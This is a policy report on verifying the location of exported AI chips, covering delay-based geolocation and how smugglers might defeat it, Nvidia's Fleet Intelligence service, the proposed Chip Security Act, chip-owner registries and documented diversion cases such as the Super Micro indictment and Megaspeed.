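An error of 100 km matters little for a data centre in Kuala Lumpur or Dubai but a great deal for one in Hanoi, which is roughly 130 km from the Chinese border. A landmark in Hanoi could rule out every place in China by the physical limit alone only if the chip replied within 1.3 milliseconds, which leaves hardly any time for routing and signing. O'Gara and colleagues also single out sites near a restricted country as needing unusually high accuracy.

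### How an owner could cheat

Virtual private networks (VPNs), which send traffic through an intermediate computer, can hide a network address, but they can't shorten the delay, only lengthen it. A longer delay, including one the owner adds deliberately, only widens the area where the chip could be. A round trip of 200 milliseconds allows a distance of 20,000 km, which covers the entire globe. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) notes that an area too large to be useful would itself be a reason for suspicion.

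A smuggler needs a way to answer quickly from the permitted country while the chip works elsewhere. Most AI chips can't communicate with a landmark on their own, so the server's host processor does it. If the host could answer the timed messages by itself, a smuggler could leave it in Kuala Lumpur, take the chip to Shenzhen and still pass the check. The chip therefore has to sign each timed reply, with the host only passing the signature on. The detour to Shenzhen and back, about 2,500 km each way, would then add at least 25 milliseconds to the response time.

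This defence fails if the smuggler can extract the secret key, because a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur could then sign every challenge as if it were the chip. The smuggler would need to extract a separate key for each chip. According to Nvidia's documents, the key is on the chip itself, and Petrie told AI Frontiers that it is very small and hard to remove. Tee and Happel still treat extraction as a real danger in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, and propose identifying chips by tiny physical differences instead of by keys. Their prototype recognised individual chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

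A smuggler could also target the landmarks, because anybody who controls one can make it report a false time. Sheng and colleagues designed their calculation to tolerate a certain share of dishonest landmarks, so a smuggler would have to take over several near the claimed location. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, also warn about dark fibre, spare cable that a company can lease for its own traffic. It could give a smuggler the unusually direct connection that deceives a calibrated system. An investigator could check for this by tracing the messages' route.

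### Demonstrations on the H100

At least one group has tried delay-based verification on Nvidia's H100. Avellar and Grunewald call the result a successful but "rudimentary" prototype. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the demonstration used servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial service for running programs on Google's computers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says there are several working prototypes.

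None of these accounts names the people who ran the tests or gives the number of landmarks, the chip's true location or the size of the error. No accuracy figures for the H100 appear to be public. The demonstration does show that the chip can sign a reply for a timed check, and that the Verifier doesn't need to build special landmarks. It provides no evidence of how the method would perform with thousands of chips in Southeast Asia, or against an owner who tried to deceive the Verifier.

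Renting the landmark servers keeps the cost low. Transformer cites an estimate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, which gives the $2.5–12.5 million a year that Avellar and Grunewald quote for the network. They also quote less than $1 million for developing the firmware, which covers writing the update but not persuading or forcing owners to install it.

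Chip companies have been less confident about tracking chips in public than in private. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called compulsory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a member of Congress who supports such a rule, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond when journalists asked for confirmation. Both statements may be accurate, because a company may be able to write tracking software that nobody has yet tested worldwide.

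### Other ways to locate a chip

Satellite positioning is an alternative that can be accurate to within a few metres. GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of most data centres, so the owner would have to install an antenna on the building and connect it to the servers. A nearby transmitter can also imitate GPS signals. Galileo, the European system, now broadcasts signals with a cryptographic proof of origin, which makes imitation much harder. Even a genuine signal only shows where the antenna is, so inspectors would have to make sure that nobody was passing the data on to a chip in another country. For a site near a border, inspectors could check satellite data and delay measurements against each other.

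Network addresses are easy to look up, and commercial databases often assign them to the correct country. But an owner can lie about a chip's location by using a VPN, which replaces the real address with one from somewhere else. For this reason, *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) rejected them as a way to prove a server's identity.

Operators can also declare where their chips are. A declaration gives inspectors an exact address to visit, but it is only reliable if the operator is honest. Shipping documents add some evidence because several companies have to record the same journey. Avellar and Grunewald still rate the effectiveness of document checks as low, since smugglers can forge papers and hide behind shell companies.

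On-site inspectors can see the chips and read their serial numbers, but visits are expensive and a determined owner can deceive the inspectors. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, after the real servers had gone to China, the group filled a site with non-working copies with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check that the equipment works and, ideally, have a running chip prove its identity with its secret key.

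Video calls let an auditor inspect a site without travelling. The auditor can tell the staff to walk to a certain rack, open a server or hold up a code, which makes it harder for them to pass off a recording as live video. They may still deceive the auditor with software that alters video in real time.

Avellar and Grunewald also suggest randomly asking owners to send in particular chips. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip by an established courier to a nearby US embassy or trade office, where staff would examine and return it. The short deadline limits how far the chip can have travelled, much as the round-trip time does for a signal. This limit is far looser, though, because a smuggler could fly a chip from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur in a few hours. The courier's record of where it collected the chip therefore matters as much as the deadline.

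| Method | Accuracy | Cost | Resistance to false reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's declaration | Exact address, if true | Very low | None without other evidence |
| Network address | Often the right country | Very low | Low; a VPN is enough to change it |
| Satellite positioning | Metres, but for the antenna | An antenna and wiring at each site | Low for GPS; better with authenticated signals |
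| Signal delay | About 100 km in good conditions | Under $1 million for firmware and $2.5–12.5 million a year for landmarks | High while the chip's key stays secret |
| Video inspection | The room shown on camera | Medium | Medium; staff could fake the video |
| Random return request | Within courier range | Shipping, storage and trained staff | High, if staff can recognise copies |
| On-site inspection | The exact rack | High | High, but owners can stage a visit |

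Delay measurements and inspections work best together. The measurements can run continuously on every connected chip, and inspectors can use the results to choose the few sites to visit. They can then check the chips that the measurements can't locate, including every chip without an outside connection.

### Chips that don't answer

Some data centres are air-gapped, meaning their owners keep them physically separate from the internet for security, so landmarks outside the site cannot reach the chips. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Chip Security Act would let such sites use on-site audits or certificates from US companies that control the chips. An owner could also place a landmark inside the site, but somebody would then have to verify that landmark's location.

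Delay measurements are also impossible while a chip is in a crate or a warehouse. This is a serious gap because, according to Transformer, smugglers typically divert chips during transport. In a typical scheme, a shell company in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, sends them to China and disappears. These chips might never respond to a landmark. A Verifier would notice only if it knew which chips the exporter had shipped and had set a deadline for each chip's first response.

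A chip's failure to respond doesn't by itself show where the chip is. The owner may have switched it off, sold it or changed a firewall setting, or the chip may have broken. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing centre, which had to replace about 0.45% of them per year. At that rate, 450 of every 100,000 chips would permanently stop responding each year without anyone breaking a rule.

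If a single chip stops responding, the most likely explanation is a fault, but if 2,000 chips at one site stop on the same day and stay silent for a month, the Verifier has good reason to send an inspector. An owner whose chip has broken can also produce it as evidence. The outline therefore proposes that owners report whenever they sell a chip or take it out of service, so that leaving a silence unexplained would itself break the rules. It also recommends comparing measurements over hours or days before accusing an owner, because networks can have temporary faults.

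A government could also require chips to slow down or stop unless they regularly proved where they were. A smuggler could then no longer avoid the check by disconnecting the chip. But a network failure or calibration error could also shut down an honest owner's data centre.

### How Fleet Intelligence works

Nvidia (2026) made Fleet Intelligence generally available for free in May 2026, after trials with customers such as the cloud companies Lambda and IREN. The customer installs an agent, a program that runs on each server's host processor. The agent reads each AI chip's temperature, power use, clock speed, memory use and errors, and the customer can view the results for all its chips on a dashboard in Nvidia's cloud service. The agent can't change the server's settings. Nvidia has published the source code so customers can check what the agent collects.

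Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the information the agent gathers about each machine, including the server's public network address and every AI chip's serial number and unique identifier. The list does not include a country or coordinates.

The service also checks the chips' firmware and configuration by remote attestation, daily or on request, but only for the Blackwell generation and its successor, Vera Rubin. Fleet Intelligence can monitor chips of the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The H100 is capable of attestation, but Nvidia's service doesn't support it for Hopper chips. For now, Fleet Intelligence can't verify the identity of many of the chips that smugglers have traded.

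#### How Nvidia derives the location

Nvidia did not say in its launch announcement how the service determines a chip's location. In December 2025, a company official said the software would use the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers and would perform about as well as other internet-based services, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. Nvidia has not published the number or locations of these servers, its calculation method or any measured error.

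It is also unclear what the chip's signature covers. CafeF reports that it covers the network delay, but Nvidia's announcement mentions signatures only for the firmware and configuration data. This matters because the agent runs on a computer that the owner controls, and anyone can modify a copy of its published code. If the chip doesn't sign each timed reply, an owner might be able to send a genuine attestation from one country and timing data from another. Nvidia may have a defence against this, but it hasn't released enough information for outsiders to assess it.

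#### Who receives the location

Reports differ on who sees a chip's location. Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026 that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software. TechRadar reports that, under the new rule for neoclouds, Nvidia is to verify locations during BIS inspections, while eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations* says the operators would do this for BIS audits. None of the three reports describes a continuous feed of locations to the US government.

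#### Would it find a smuggled chip?

Fleet Intelligence would probably not locate a chip whose owner refused to cooperate. The owner could choose not to install the agent, remove it or block its connection, and the chip would work as before. Nvidia stresses that its chips contain no tracking hardware and no remote off-switch. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged the service unlikely to be a meaningful control on smuggling while it was entirely optional, because operators could decline to take part.

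The new duty changes this for neoclouds that want to keep buying from Nvidia. They would have to explain why chips had vanished from their dashboards or never appeared there. The service could also expose a careless buyer who installed the agent on smuggled chips, since their serial numbers would show up under the wrong customer or in the wrong country. A shell company that intends to disappear after one purchase has little reason to care about either risk. Nvidia also plans to inspect some sites in person after delivery, which could catch such a company if the visit came soon enough.

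The system still covers few chips. Nvidia counted about 100,000 in it at the end of November, equal to about 2.5% of the nearly four million data-centre processors that it shipped in 2023 alone, by the earlier estimate. If a chip outside the system went missing, BIS could learn of it only from sales records or an inspector.

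## Who must report where chips are?

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring checks on where exported AI chips end up. A bill that would require them, the Chip Security Act, was close to a final vote. Nvidia had begun to make such checks a condition of doing business with some customers.

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives in May 2025 with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, leads the Senate version. Lawmakers have rewritten the text several times and had not released the final wording by 4 December. A detailed recent version is the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga proposed in June as an addition to the annual defence bill.

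### What the bill would require

The June text covers AI chips, and computers containing them, that fall under certain codes in the US export-control list. It excludes products not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming cards, as well as ordinary processors and chips for network switches. It doesn't apply inside the United States, so an H100 in Texas would need no location check until somebody exported it.

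Any covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country would need a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable checks on whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern". That term covers any country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and any other country the Commerce Secretary names. The duty begins when a chip moves or changes hands, so a chip already installed in Malaysia would apparently be exempt until its owner re-exported or transferred it.

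Despite the name, the mechanism doesn't have to be part of the chip. The text permits:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic attestations, in which a US-based company, its subsidiary or another body that Commerce considers reliable confirms that all the chips are accounted for;
- signal checks against a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
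- any other method, or combination of methods, that Commerce finds can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

A US company that gives attestations must also certify that it continuously controls the chips' operation, repair and disposal.

The Commerce Secretary chooses among these methods, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, and can set different requirements for different regions and companies. Commerce might accept attestations from a large US cloud company in Germany but demand signal checks from a new neocloud in Malaysia. Commerce could satisfy the bill with audits alone. It could also require a tag on every chip that leaves the country, which is how Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, has described it.

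The bill does not direct the Commerce Secretary to require off-switches, geofencing (which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area) or physical changes to hardware for location checks. It does not ban these measures either, since Commerce would keep its other export-control powers. The Secretary could waive the bill's requirements after finding that they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness, conflicted with national security, and left a problem with foreign chips that existing powers couldn't solve. Congress would get at least 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

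Commerce could also keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user. To maintain it, the department could demand information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips. A company that refused would violate the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US law on such exports.

The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the extra work would occupy ten full-time employees at BIS and cost $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Those employees would write the rules, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate includes no government inspectors, which suggests that companies would have to arrange most of the audits.

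### How the text changed

The original *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the U.S. House of Representatives was stricter and faster. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critical blog post, quotes the main passages of the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. The June amendment is close to the committee version but weakens the duty to report.

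| | May 2025, as introduced | March 2026, committee version | June 2026, proposed amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year |
| What exported chips need | Location verification | A mechanism for checking whether anyone has diverted the chip | The same, as far as it fits Commerce's own recommendations |
| Reporting to BIS | Licence holders must report credible information about diversion or tampering | The final rule must include a duty to report failed checks | The final rule may include such a duty |
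| Study of stronger mechanisms | Due within one year | Due within two years | Due within two years |
| Use of stronger mechanisms | Commerce must require any it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

The longer deadline and the wider choice of methods both appeared well before the committee vote. A draft submitted to the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2025 listed audits and certifications, and an amendment that Huizenga drafted for the House in August 2025 gave Commerce a year. Rehman assumes that pressure from the chip industry extended the deadlines, but offers no evidence.

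In the May 2025 version, the licensed exporter had to report if it obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. The committee version instead required a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time for checks or repairs. A chip that stayed unresponsive would then have to be reported even if nobody had evidence of smuggling.

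The June amendment keeps that wording but lets Commerce leave the duty out. It also doesn't specify who would have to report. Commerce would first ask for public comments on which kinds of company the rules should cover and how those companies should share information securely. If the final law follows this text, who must report could depend on a future regulation.

If the president signed the June text on 20 December 2026, Commerce would have to send Congress its recommendations by 18 July 2027, propose regulations by 16 September and have the final rule in force by 20 December 2027. Under the original 180-day limit, location verification would have become compulsory by 18 June 2027. The study of stronger mechanisms would be due in December 2028, and Commerce could wait until December 2030 before requiring any of them. These are the latest dates allowed, and Rehman wants campaigners to press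 Commerce to act much sooner.

### Status on 4 December 2026

The committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026 by 42 votes to 0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a release from the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga. Supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century.

The House passed its version of the defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). According to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), that version had nothing comparable to the chip restrictions proposed in the Senate. Senators planned to add the Chip Security Act and two related bills. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and the Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines. A Chinese embassy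 spokesman rejected the plan as a disruption of global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

The effort gained support in November after a scandal at Nvidia. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a customer under investigation for suspected smuggling. US officials reportedly suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence. The Republican Speaker of the House and the House Democratic leader both supported adding chip restrictions to the defence bill.

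On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, approved including all three bills in the defence package. Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, that he was the last lawmaker who had to agree and that the bills had undergone "minimal changes". Negotiators expected to release the full package within days. The Chip Security Act was not yet law, because both chambers still had to pass the package and the president had to sign it.

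Before news of Scott's approval, the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, gave at least a couple of the chip measures up to a 65% chance of passing. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher argued that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wanted the military spending. But the administration could still press for last-minute changes. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House got a different chip measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the defence package.

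### The dispute over feasibility

Supporters see the bill as a way to make existing export controls work. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, argues that smuggled chips power Chinese AI models and that the new checks would make smuggling harder. The bill could also benefit the industry, because Commerce would have to consider whether chips with security mechanisms could go to more countries under looser rules.

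The Semiconductor Industry Association objects that compulsory tracking is untested and may be infeasible. That objection is strongest against signal checks and much weaker against audits and inventories, which companies have long done. The June text also limits the first requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law, so Commerce couldn't require a method that didn't yet work.

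Foster's account of his private talks with Nvidia casts further doubt on the objection. According to Newsroom America, he said its representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". The remark leaves unclear what accuracy they had in mind or how determined a smuggler they were thinking of. Nvidia's decision in November to require location software from customers is better evidence because it is public. It shows that Nvidia thinks the software is ready for wide use, but not that the software would catch an owner who cheated.

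Opponents also fear that the rules would drive buyers to foreign chips. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman cites a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of US controls. He adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

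The Huawei figures are weak evidence about location checks, because they come from a market where Washington already restricts sales of Nvidia's best chips. The satellite example is more relevant, because a buyer in the Gulf or Southeast Asia might well prefer a chip that doesn't report to a foreign government. The number of buyers who would switch is unknown, but it would depend partly on which methods Commerce chose, since an annual inventory is less intrusive than frequent signals to an outside server.

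Some companies would gain from the bill. Firms that sell auditing or location software would find new customers. Large US cloud companies could use the attestation route for data centres they run abroad, while a foreign competitor would have to persuade Commerce that it was reliable or accept another method. These interests are a reason to treat a company's endorsement with the same caution as Nvidia's objections, though they don't make the supporters' arguments wrong.

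### Scheduled and unannounced audits

Rehman mainly criticises the word "periodic". A data centre that knew when auditors were coming could move incriminating equipment first, or borrow chips to replace those it had sold. Rehman, who claims no legal experience, therefore wants random or very short-notice inspections alongside the scheduled ones, as in nuclear monitoring.

Suppose a company has diverted 500 of its 5,000 chips and can borrow replacements for a week. An annual inventory on a date the company knows in advance would count 5,000 chips. Inspectors who came unannounced on a random day would have about a 98% chance of arriving outside that week. They would still need to check the chips' identities, in case the company had put fakes in place.

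The bill's sponsors don't appear to have replied publicly, but the June text allows a remedy. "Periodic" doesn't rule out surprise visits, and Commerce could require them in its regulations. A separate clause lets the Secretary verify a chip's ownership and location in any manner the Secretary considers appropriate. Whether audits become a serious check depends on what Commerce requires and how much access foreign governments and data-centre owners allow.

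### Nvidia's own requirements

Nvidia has moved faster than Congress. Fleet Intelligence was voluntary at first, but in early November 2026 Tom's Hardware reported, citing Bloomberg, that cloud companies in Southeast Asia now had to enrol to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Partners get a public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips, which gave Nvidia some leverage without a legal requirement. It was unclear whether existing partners would also have to enrol.

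The 30 November announcement extended the requirement to all non-US neoclouds. It came the day before Huang was due to answer questions from House committees behind closed doors, and three days before his public Senate hearing. Nvidia also promised a chief compliance officer and a vice president for global intelligence and national security, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*.

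Reports differ on which neoclouds the new rule covers. Martin says it applies to "non-U.S." neoclouds, while The Business Times refers to neoclouds outside the United States. A US company that rents out chips from a data centre in Malaysia would be exempt under the first description but possibly not under the second.

Nvidia has not given a start date or said exactly how locations will be verified during audits (TecnoAndroid, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026). It has not disclosed the penalties either, but the most obvious one would be to stop supplying a customer. That could be a severe threat to a neocloud planning to expand, but not to one that already has all the chips it wants.

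The 100,000 chips in the system are a tiny share of Nvidia's total sales. They equal about 11% of the nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips that, according to Lau and colleagues, Commerce had approved for Chinese buyers by May 2026. None of the approved chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted its H200 shipments to China. It is unclear from the count how many of the 100,000 chips are abroad, where the risk of diversion arises.

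Nvidia's policy applies only to its own chips, and the company can change it at any time. It covers neoclouds but not the many other organisations that buy AI chips, such as universities and manufacturers. The Chip Security Act would apply to every exporter of covered chips, and Commerce could require different checks for riskier buyers. Fleet Intelligence might qualify as a permitted mechanism, but Commerce would have to decide whether software on the owner's server was secure enough.

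### Location without computation

None of these requirements would produce a record of what a chip computes. Fleet Intelligence can show that a chip is busy, but it keeps no copy or hash of the model's weights. An audit or attestation under the Chip Security Act would show only that the chips were where they should be.

The original bill would also have required Commerce to study "workload verification methods", which would check the work a chip is doing, and ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function. The June text omits both. It still lets the Secretary study any other method of preventing unauthorised use, which could include recording computation, but Congress would no longer specifically ask for that research.

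A separate Commerce rule, in force since 19 November 2026, restricts some remote access to chips by Chinese companies, but it too covers who uses the chips, not what they train. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips and a check before a chip could connect. That would bring US law closer to the off-switch proposals, though an inspector couldn't tell from a licence alone which model a chip was training.

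## How can governments know who holds large numbers of AI chips?

Location checks and random inspections both need a list of chips and their owners, and no government has a complete one. Chipmakers know fairly precisely how many AI chips they produce, but after the chips leave the factory, the records are scattered across server makers, distributors, customs offices and data centres in many countries.

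### From the wafer to the scrapyard

An AI chip begins as one of several dozen identical pieces, called dies, on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Many companies then handle it, and each keeps its own records.

| Stage | Who holds records now | How custody can be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer production | The foundry (a factory that makes chips for other companies) and the designer that ordered them | The designer may be working secretly for a banned company |
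| Cutting, testing and packaging | The packaging company, which joins the die to its memory | Working dies leave as scrap or vanish between plants |
| Server assembly | The server maker, which knows the serial numbers and the customer | The customer or a dishonest salesperson names a false end user |
| Distribution | Distributors, freight companies and customs offices | Resellers relabel the servers or mix chips into larger orders |
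| Use in a data centre | The operator, and Nvidia if the operator uses Fleet Intelligence | The operator moves the servers on or never installs them |
| Resale | The buyer and the seller | Neither may tell the chipmaker |
| Disposal | The owner and the recycler | Someone sells a chip that the owner has written off as broken |

US rules cover the early stages of the chip supply chain most closely. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gave foundries and packaging companies extra procedures for checking their customers. Since November 2026, these companies have also needed a licence to transfer certain advanced chips if the designer is neither "approved" nor "authorized", according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary of new BIS rules by the law firm Holland & Knight.

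AI chips become harder to track once they are built into servers. A server often holds eight of them, and customs forms usually list its product type and value but not the chips' identifiers. A reseller in a third country may be the only company that knows both where a server came from and where it went.

### Why production is easier to count

Only a few companies can make the parts for AI chips. TSMC manufactures the main processors for Nvidia and AMD and does much of the advanced packaging. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. An inspector could check these companies' records against each other. For example, Nvidia's B200 uses eight stacks of this memory, so a plant that reports packaging a million B200s should have received about eight million stacks.

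Shavit suggests monitoring the key machines in chip factories by continuous video, much as inspectors oversee the production of nuclear fuel. Governments would also need to detect new factories, and could do so by tracking sales of the lithography machines that print circuits on wafers.

Production figures can also be used to estimate the world's total stock. The research institute Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents and counts a B200 as about 2.5. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts 660,000 H100-equivalents at roughly 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million. Because the 3% is rounded, the total could be anywhere from 19 to 26 million.

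Governments can't calculate who owns the chips in a comparable way. A chip may change hands several times, and the buyer on the invoice may be a subsidiary, a leasing company or a front for someone else.

Governments could instead look for the data centres. Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips to be more reliable, because a state may be able to hide a data centre, and new training methods let many small sites train a model together. They recommend doing both, with more emphasis on the chips.

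### The chip-owner directory

The directory that Shavit proposes would link each chip's unique identifier to its current owner. It would work as follows:

1. The chipmaker burns an identifier into the chip that nobody can change later.
2. Each company that handles the wafer, the die or the chip takes responsibility for it on receipt. If it goes missing, the most recent holder has to answer for it.
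3. When the chip reaches its final owner, the directory lists it under that owner's name.
4. The owner reports every later sale, loss or breakage.
5. Inspectors choose identifiers at random and ask the listed owners to produce those chips.

The inspections that collect weight snapshots would also carry out the fifth step. Shavit thinks owners could manage the reporting, because most buyers are data-centre operators with valuable equipment to look after. He would exempt private individuals as long as they held only a small fraction of the chips.

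Random checks could also measure smuggling. If smugglers had taken 3% of the 22 million equally powerful chips in a directory, inspectors who asked to see 76 chips at random would have a 90% chance of finding at least one that its owner couldn't produce. If they asked to see 2,000, they would expect about 60 to be missing. They could then estimate the total number missing at roughly 500,000 to 830,000, a much narrower range than in any published estimate of smuggling. However, some chips would be missing for innocent reasons, and inspectors would have to be able to recognise fakes.

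#### Who would run it

For export controls, a single government could keep the directory. Commerce's optional record under the Chip Security Act would not include chips that stayed in the United States.

No state can monitor the whole supply chain alone, so a treaty would need something broader. Shavit proposes a consortium of governments to keep the directory for all of them, much as the IAEA carries out inspections for its members. Scher and Thiergart point out that the task is easier when only a few countries have large numbers of chips, since fewer governments have to take part. Export controls help keep the number of such countries small.

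The directory would also have to include chips already in use. Scher and Thiergart suggest starting with owners' declarations and a physical count, then installing cameras to make sure the declared chips stay in place. This could be awkward under a treaty between the United States and China, because China would have to declare chips that had reached its companies in violation of US law. It would probably want a promise that nobody would lose the chips or be prosecuted for having them.

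#### When chips go missing

If an owner reports that a large number of its chips are lost or destroyed beyond recognition, Shavit would have the consortium investigate whether it is lying. Smaller losses are harder to judge. At the failure rate of 0.45% a year from the supercomputing centre mentioned earlier, about 100,000 of 22 million chips would break every year. An owner could hide diverted chips by reporting a few extra failures each month. This would be much harder if the directory accepted a failure only when the owner handed in the broken chip.

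### Flagging bulk purchases

Until such a directory exists, governments and chipmakers can look for unusually large orders. Nvidia has done this at least once. Epoch AI cites a news investigation into a broker who arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese electrical appliance maker. The order was so large that Nvidia staff had to inspect the installation. The inspection apparently did not stop the deal, since Epoch includes the order's 2,400 chips in its list of alleged smuggling.

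The simplest trigger is the number of chips, but a limit of 1,000 would treat 1,000 B200s like 1,000 H100s, although the B200s are far more powerful. US export rules therefore use a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. A limit in TPP remains useful as chips become faster, and a seller can calculate an order's total from the data sheet. Orders for fast networking equipment are another clue that a buyer holds many chips, because the buyer needs this equipment to make them work together.

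A buyer who knows the limit can stay below it by spreading purchases over several months, suppliers, countries or affiliated companies. If the limit were 1,000 H100-equivalents per order, ten affiliates could buy 900 each without exceeding it. The seller would notice if it added up a year's purchases by every company with the same ultimate owner. But a server maker sees only its own sales, so somebody would have to combine the records of competing companies. Nvidia is better placed than most to spot split purchases, since its records cover the first sale of all its chips.

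Limits on order size would also miss much of the small trade. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors selling restricted chips in China, many of which sold a few dozen at a time. One vendor told the New York Times about orders of 200 to 300 chips. But two cases account for almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch's list of alleged diversions. Closer attention to the biggest buyers could therefore have a large effect, although journalists and investigators are more likely to discover large schemes than small ones.

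### What is known about diversion

Courts have confirmed only a small part of the smuggling that prosecutors and journalists describe. In December 2025, US authorities announced that they had shut down a network that trafficked or tried to traffic more than $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. A Houston company, Hao Global, and its owner had already pleaded guilty, according to Newsio's *U.S. uncovers scheme to reroute Nvidia GPUs worth $160 million to China* (2025). Based on the plea agreement, Epoch counts 1,776 H100s from the company as having reached China. Epoch's full list of alleged diversions totals about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents.

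#### The $2.5 billion indictment

The largest case on the list involves Super Micro, and the defendants allegedly prepared copies of servers for inspectors. In *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the Justice Department alleges that a company in Southeast Asia, which it calls Company-1, ordered the servers and signed false papers naming itself as the end user. The manufacturer often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to Company-1. A shipping company then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes for China.

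Company-1's purchases in 2024 and 2025 totaled $2.5 billion, and news reports often treat that whole amount as smuggled. Prosecutors give a specific figure only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China. They also allege that the scheme as a whole sent "massive quantities" there. Epoch assumes the total sent to China was worth between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

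None of this had been proved in court when prosecutors published the charges in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Super Micro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw had pleaded not guilty and that prosecutors had not charged the company. Another of the three defendants was still a fugitive at the time of the indictment.

#### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company founded in Singapore in 2023, is the second-largest case. According to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch quotes, it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025. Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites and counted equipment equal to about 86,000 chips.

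The 50,000-chip difference is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that the chips went to China. Some may have been in storage, in transit or with a legitimate buyer. Epoch's calculation allows for the possibility that none were diverted. Megaspeed says it complies with all laws. In November 2026 it hired a US law firm to count its chips and review its compliance, according to wallstreet-online's *Nvidia-Affäre* (2026).

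On 23 November, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia to the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign companies. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything covered by US export rules, and BIS will normally refuse. The rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not claim that any took place (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). The US criminal investigation and a separate one in Singapore were still under way at the time (Liang, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, 2026).

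#### Evidence from public records

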